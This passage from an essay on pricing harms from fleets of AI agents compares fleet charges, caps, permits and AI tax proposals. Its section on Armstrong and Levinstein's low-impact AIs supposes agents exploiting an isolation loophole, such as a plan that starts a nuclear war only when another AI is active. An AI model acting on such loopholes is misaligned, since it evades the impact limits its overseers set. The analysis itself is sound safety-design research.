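In the pollution example, ten agents stayed on a dirty machine although they would all have been better off moving to a clean one together. A company that runs all ten can move them together, but it may have no reason to. If its bill is the sum of ten separate marginal penalties, it pays nothing on either machine, because removing any one agent doesn't reduce the pollution. If the designer charges the company for the difference its whole fleet makes to the pollution, it pays £100 on the dirty machine and £10 on the clean one.

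### Removing a fleet instead of one agent

A fleet's marginal harm is the harm when everyone acts minus the harm without any of that fleet's agents. The table shows what ten robots pay in total for £100 of damage.

| | Squared curve | Square-root curve |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate robots | £190 | £51 |
| Two fleets of five | £150 | £59 |
| One fleet of ten | £100 | £100 |

A single fleet pays exactly the total on any curve, because removing it removes all the damage. With several fleets, the gap between charges and harm depends on how many there are and how they divide the activity, so two fleets of 500 robots each overpay by the same proportion as two fleets of five. On the squared curve, the ratio of charges to harm is 2 minus the sum of the squares of the fleets' shares. If one company runs nine of the ten robots and another runs the tenth, that sum is 0.81 + 0.01, and the charges come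 to £118 for £100 of harm. Economists use the same sum, called the Herfindahl index, to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

When damage saturates, grouping agents helps little until almost all of them are in one fleet. In the earlier example, 100 agents could each leak the same file, and their separate penalties covered 3 per cent of the expected harm. Ten fleets of ten would cover 4 per cent, and two fleets of fifty only 14 per cent. Each of the two fleets is penalised only when it leaks the file and the other does not. With fifty agents in each fleet, both usually leak it.

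A charge on one agent aligns private gain with social gain for changes to that agent. A fleet charge does the same for changes to several agents at once. In the example of the ten agents, each gains £1 and together they cause £50 of harm, but no single agent had a reason to stop. One operator running all ten would earn £10 and pay £50, so it would stop them all.

But if two companies run five agents each, neither can prevent the harm by stopping, so each fleet's penalty is zero. Each company earns £5, and the group is still £40 worse off than if nobody had acted.

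Withdrawing a fleet can sometimes prevent the harm even if the fleet doesn't include every agent. In the earlier fishing example, any six of eight trawlers could wipe out the stock, so no single boat had any marginal harm. Suppose two companies own three boats each and a third owns two. If either of the larger companies withdrew, only five boats would remain and the stock would survive, so each of them pays for the entire stock. The smallest company pays nothing. Charging by company instead of by boat raises the total charge from zero to twice the harm, but it also gives each large company a reason to hold back.

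Fleet charges also give owners a reason to change who counts as a fleet. On the squared curve, five separately owned robots pay £95 in total, but £75 if their owners merge. On the square-root curve, a company with ten robots could cut its bill from £100 to £59 by moving half of them to a subsidiary. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that companies could similarly split into specialised firms to escape a tax on AI firms. A designer would therefore have to define a fleet by who controls the agents, whatever name they are registered under.

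### Copies of one model

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* that agents working together may be copies of a single base model. They count this as an advantage because it reduces misalignment within the group. But copies can also share a flaw, and then even a charge on each operator may not account for the harm.

In the earlier example, either all 100 copies of a model leak a file or none does, with a 5 per cent chance of a £1 million loss. If ten contractors run ten copies each, removing all of one contractor's copies doesn't reduce the expected loss of £50,000, because the other 90 would still leak the file. Only removing the model from all ten contractors avoids that loss.

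The designer could choose which unit to charge by asking what a single decision can change. The developer can fix the flaw in every copy with one update, so a £50,000 charge on the developer matches the effect of that decision. No contractor can prevent the leak alone, and charging each of them the full £50,000 would collect ten times the expected harm.

Identical copies also have trouble taking different roles. In the example where a £5 harm occurs only if all ten agents act, the best outcome is for nine to act and one to stay out. Copies that receive the same information and choose in the same way will either all act or all stop, unless they choose at random, which gave an average net benefit of about £7.50. An operator that controls all ten can tell one to stay out, for a net benefit of £9. A fleet charge gives the operator a reason to do this, because it gives up £1 of work to avoid the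 £5 penalty.

### When an operator already bears part of the harm

A large operator's agents often get in each other's way, as flights do at an airport. Suppose ten flights use a runway in an hour and each waits ten minutes, one for every flight in that hour, so the total delay is 100 minutes. Cancelling one flight would save 19 minutes: its own ten, plus one for each of the other nine flights.

If an airline runs six of the ten flights, five of those other nine minutes fall on its own planes. It already bears 15 of the 19 minutes, so a toll needs to cover only the remaining four. A second airline that runs the other four flights bears 13 minutes per flight and should pay for six. Both airlines then take account of the full 19 minutes. If the airport charged the larger airline for all nine minutes, it would count five of them twice, and the airline might cancel flights worth keeping. An airline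 that ran all ten flights would pay no toll.

The economist Jan Brueckner made this argument about airlines in 2002. Later economists disputed whether airlines take their own delays into account, and their studies have produced conflicting results. One reason for doubt is that a smaller rival may fill any slot that a large airline gives up. The large airline's other flights would then be as late as before, so it would have no reason to count the five minutes. A toll of four minutes would be too low, and the airport should charge the airline for all nine.

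The same question arises for a company whose agents share a server. The company loses money when one agent delays another, but an agent scored only on how quickly it finishes its own job has no incentive to avoid this. Ten such agents will crowd the server as much as ten agents from different companies would, so the designer should charge each one for the delay it causes all the others. The discount is right only if the agents' objectives, or the software that schedules them, already count the fleet's own delays. The company could check this by making the server busy with other jobs from the same fleet and seeing whether the agents send fewer requests.

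### Making each agent ignore the others

Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy for many low-impact AIs is to assess each one in isolation, the opposite of charging the whole fleet. Each AI is indifferent to the others, so it judges its impact as though they were switched off. In effect, the designer penalizes its isolated harm instead of its marginal harm.

This works well for overdetermined harm. When two household robots each open a door and either draught alone would break the vase, each robot is now penalised for the whole vase, because its penalty is calculated as if the other door were shut. In the £50 example, each of the ten agents compares a £1 gain with a £50 penalty and stops, whatever the others are doing, so the bad equilibrium disappears.

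The drawback is that agents may refuse work that would do no further harm. If the harm is only £5, the best outcome is for all ten to act, but each still compares £1 with £5 and does not act. In the file example, the 100 isolated penalties would total £5 million, about five times the expected harm.

The remedy fails when it takes several agents to cause a harm. In the laser example, Alice and Bob are willing to deflect the asteroid because each ignores the case in which the other is switched on, however likely that is. The same loophole would also allow damage. A delivery robot built like Alice would follow 99 others onto the footbridge because it considers only the case in which the bridge is empty.

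The example also depends on the AIs being unable to observe each other. If they were robots that could move around, each would have to act as though the other were off, even while watching it work. Armstrong and Levinstein expect such robots to invent complicated explanations for what they see, and their behaviour would then be likely to become undefined. Agents that share a codebase or a message board would constantly have this problem.

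They consider letting each AI learn general rules, such as "don't take over the world", from the case where the other AI is off, and apply them when both are on. But some rules look harmless in the first case and are disastrous in the second. For example, a plan that does nothing if the other AI is off but starts a nuclear war if it is on has no impact in the case the AI learned from. They found no easy way to separate natural rules from artificial ones like this.

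Charging each agent the larger of its isolated and marginal harm still misses the damage done by the eight trawlers. One boat alone can't wipe out the stock, and removing one boat from the eight doesn't save it, so both figures are zero. Accounting for this damage requires either removing several boats at once in the comparison or limiting the total catch directly.

### Caps and permits

With a limit on each agent, the total can still grow as agents are added. If every robot may cross the firm lawn once a day, ten robots do £100 of damage and a hundred do £10,000, even though none breaks the rule. A cap sets the total and divides it among the agents, usually by issuing permits.

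Suppose crossing the firm lawn would save one robot £20, the next £18, and so on down to £2 for the tenth. The net benefit is highest if the first five cross, since the fifth saves £12 and adds £9 of damage, while the sixth would save £10 and add £11. If the operator issues five permits and allows trading, the permits trade at between £10 and £12 and end up with these five robots, whoever held them at the start.

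If ten more robots with the same range of savings arrive, the permit price rises but the damage stays at £25. This is the main advantage of a cap over a limit on each robot. However, seven crossings would now be best, so keeping the cap at five loses £6 of net benefit.

A system can have tradable permits without capping the total. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose permits for the power that AI companies use to run their models. A government would give company i a free allowance of

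Aᵢ = Oᵢ × B × Cᵢ

Here Oᵢ is the amount of computing the company does, B is a benchmark for the power each computation should need, and Cᵢ is an adjustment, normally 1. A company that doubles its computing doubles its allowance, and a new company gets its own allowance. Bornstein and Bedi criticise an older scheme, in which companies earn credits for staying below a baseline, because total emissions can still rise as new companies enter. Their own formula has the same weakness, but they chose that formula so that companies would not have to turn away users or move abroad.

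They also prove that companies would do less computing under their system, because each computation uses up part of an allowance the company could have sold. The proof treats the allowance as fixed. If the allowance rises in proportion to computing, a company that exactly meets the benchmark gains as much allowance as it uses and has no reason to compute less. It could still profit by using less power per computation, which is the proposal's main purpose. Basing allowances on a two-year average of past use, as the European Union's carbon market does, would delay the problem but not remove it.

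### Prices against quantities

An operator who knew the value of every agent's work could reach the best outcome with either a price or a cap. Usually the operator doesn't know these values, and the two then lead to different errors. The economist Martin Weitzman gave the best-known rule for choosing between them in 1974. As Kaplow and Shavell (2002) describe it in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, a fixed price is better if the marginal cost of cutting back changes more steeply than the marginal harm, and a cap is better if the marginal harm is steeper.

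Suppose X units of activity cause damage of D = X² pounds, so the damage from one more unit rises by £2 with each unit. The best level of activity is equally likely to be three units or five, and the operator has to choose a policy before finding out which. It can cap activity at four units or charge £8 per unit, which is the damage from one more unit when activity is at four.

In the first column of the table, the value of an extra unit of work starts at £9 or £15 and falls by £1 with each unit done. In the second, it starts at £18 or £30 and falls by £4.

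| | Value falls by £1 per unit | Value falls by £4 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Best activity | 3 or 5 | 3 or 5 |
| Activity with a price of £8 | 1 or 7 | 2.5 or 5.5 |
| Activity with a cap of 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average loss with the price | £6.00 | £0.75 |
| Average loss with the cap | £1.50 | £3.00 |

The cap does better when the value of extra work falls slowly, because a small error in the price then causes a large change in activity. When that value falls quickly, the price does better because it keeps agents close to the best level of activity, while the cap stops them from adjusting. The rule favours a cap just below a likely tipping point because marginal harm rises very steeply there. On the footbridge, for example, each robot's marginal harm rises from £5,400 with 80 robots to £24,200 with 90.

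Kaplow and Shavell reply that the argument for caps depends on keeping the price fixed. If a single operator runs all the agents, a regulator can charge it for the total damage, X², so each further unit costs about 2X. The operator then chooses three units or five, whichever is right, and the loss in the table falls to zero in both columns. The regulator needs to know only the damage curve for this, while to set the best cap or fixed price it must also estimate what the work may be worth. A cap is a crude version of this charge, zero up to the limit and prohibitive above it.

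They extend the argument to uncertain damage, where the charge should equal the expected harm. A company that ran every robot on the footbridge would pay £159,000 for 90 robots on it and £500,000 for 100, and would decide how many crossings were worth the charge. Charging this way gives the best result available without better knowledge of the threshold, provided that uncertainty about the harm is unrelated to uncertainty about the value of the work.

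The reply is weaker when many operators share the damage, because the right price depends on what everyone else does. Kaplow and Shavell admit that nobody knows the combined activity of all operators in advance, and that this part of their case rests partly on informal judgement. They expect firms to learn to predict the price after a few periods, or the regulator to adjust it each period until it is close to the marginal harm. That is plausible for factories whose output changes slowly, but less convincing for AI agents whose traffic can overload a service within hours. However, a service that measures its own load could change its price much faster than a tax authority could.

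A price also works only on agents whose objectives or owners respond to it. The scrapers that overloaded Wikidata's query service did not slow down when the service's performance dropped, so engineers had to restrict them. A server can enforce a limit on total requests whether or not the agents respond to a price.

Kaplow and Shavell also describe a scheme in which each permit carries a usage fee equal to the damage done by one more unit. On the firm lawn, the fees rise from £1 to £3, £5, £7, £9, £11 and so on. With the original ten robots, five permits are worth using, and their fees total £25, which equals the damage from five crossings. When ten more robots arrive, seven permits are worth using, and the operator doesn't have to recalculate a cap. Permits with lower fees sell for higher prices, so robots still face the full marginal cost, and the extra money goes to the seller.

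This depends on each unit adding more damage than the last. On the waterlogged lawn, the first permit would cost £40 and the tenth £1. A single robot would choose the £1 permit and do £40 of damage.

Saturation also causes a simpler rule they propose to fail. The rule is to issue more permits whenever the market price is above the marginal harm and fewer when it is below. They note that this can stop at a local optimum if the damage curve is not convex. In the £50 example with all ten agents acting, a permit is worth £1 to an agent and cancelling one would prevent no harm. An operator following the rule would therefore not withdraw any permits, even though withdrawing all ten would leave the group £40 better off.

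### Proposals to tax or limit AI

Most of the recent proposals tax something easy to count. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, call for research on a token tax, a percentage added to the price of the text a model processes and produces. The tax is meant to protect public revenue and living standards if AI replaces workers, so its rate does not depend on damage. The tax would be lower for an agent that deletes a company's backups with one short command than for an agent that writes a long, harmless report. It would also exempt services sold to other businesses, where many agents work.

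Tokens are an uneven measure even of activity. Irwin and colleagues note that the same sentence can have a different number of tokens in another language or with another company's software, and they suggest separate rates for different families of models.

Taxes on electricity target a particular harm more closely, but they can still fail to reflect differences in damage. Bornstein and Bedi discuss an earlier proposal to charge data centres $0.052 per kilowatt-hour to reduce carbon emissions and air pollution. They object that data centres would pay the same rate whether they ran on clean energy or fossil fuels.

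Faivre and Cen say that the rate of a corrective tax should approximate the marginal external cost, which is the harm that one more unit of the activity does to other people. They add that this cost is often unknown and varies from place to place. A gallon of water does more harm where water is scarce, for example, and the harm from a model that helps hackers is uncertain until somebody misuses it. When the exact cost is unknown, they accept a uniform rate on a measurable proxy as second best. They doubt that some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, should have a price at all.

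They also want taxes to fund oversight and support the people AI harms. A tax at the marginal rate would raise more than enough to compensate everyone affected if damage is convex, but too little if damage is concave, and the government would then have to find the rest elsewhere.

An electricity rule in Ohio covers a cost that marginal charges leave out. According to Faivre and Cen, large data centres there must pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Once a utility has built new power lines, it does not get the money back when one data centre leaves, just as removing one robot did not save the gardener's call-out fee. Charging for reserved capacity makes the data centres pay more of that fixed cost, so less of it falls on households.

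Other proposals would limit agents through budgets. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests auctions in which agents bid for scarce resources such as computing power, and each user starts with the same amount of a virtual currency. A user with a thousand agents would have no more to spend than a user with one. But users would bid according to how much they want the resource, so the price would leave out harm to people who take no part in the auction.

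*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that companies whose commercial agents exceed a certain level of autonomy should post financial guarantees "proportional to their scale and potential harm", through compulsory insurance or capital requirements. It accepts that private insurers may be unable to cover the wider effects of very advanced systems. The phrase "potential harm" leaves open whether an insurer should measure an agent's isolated harm, its average share or its marginal harm.
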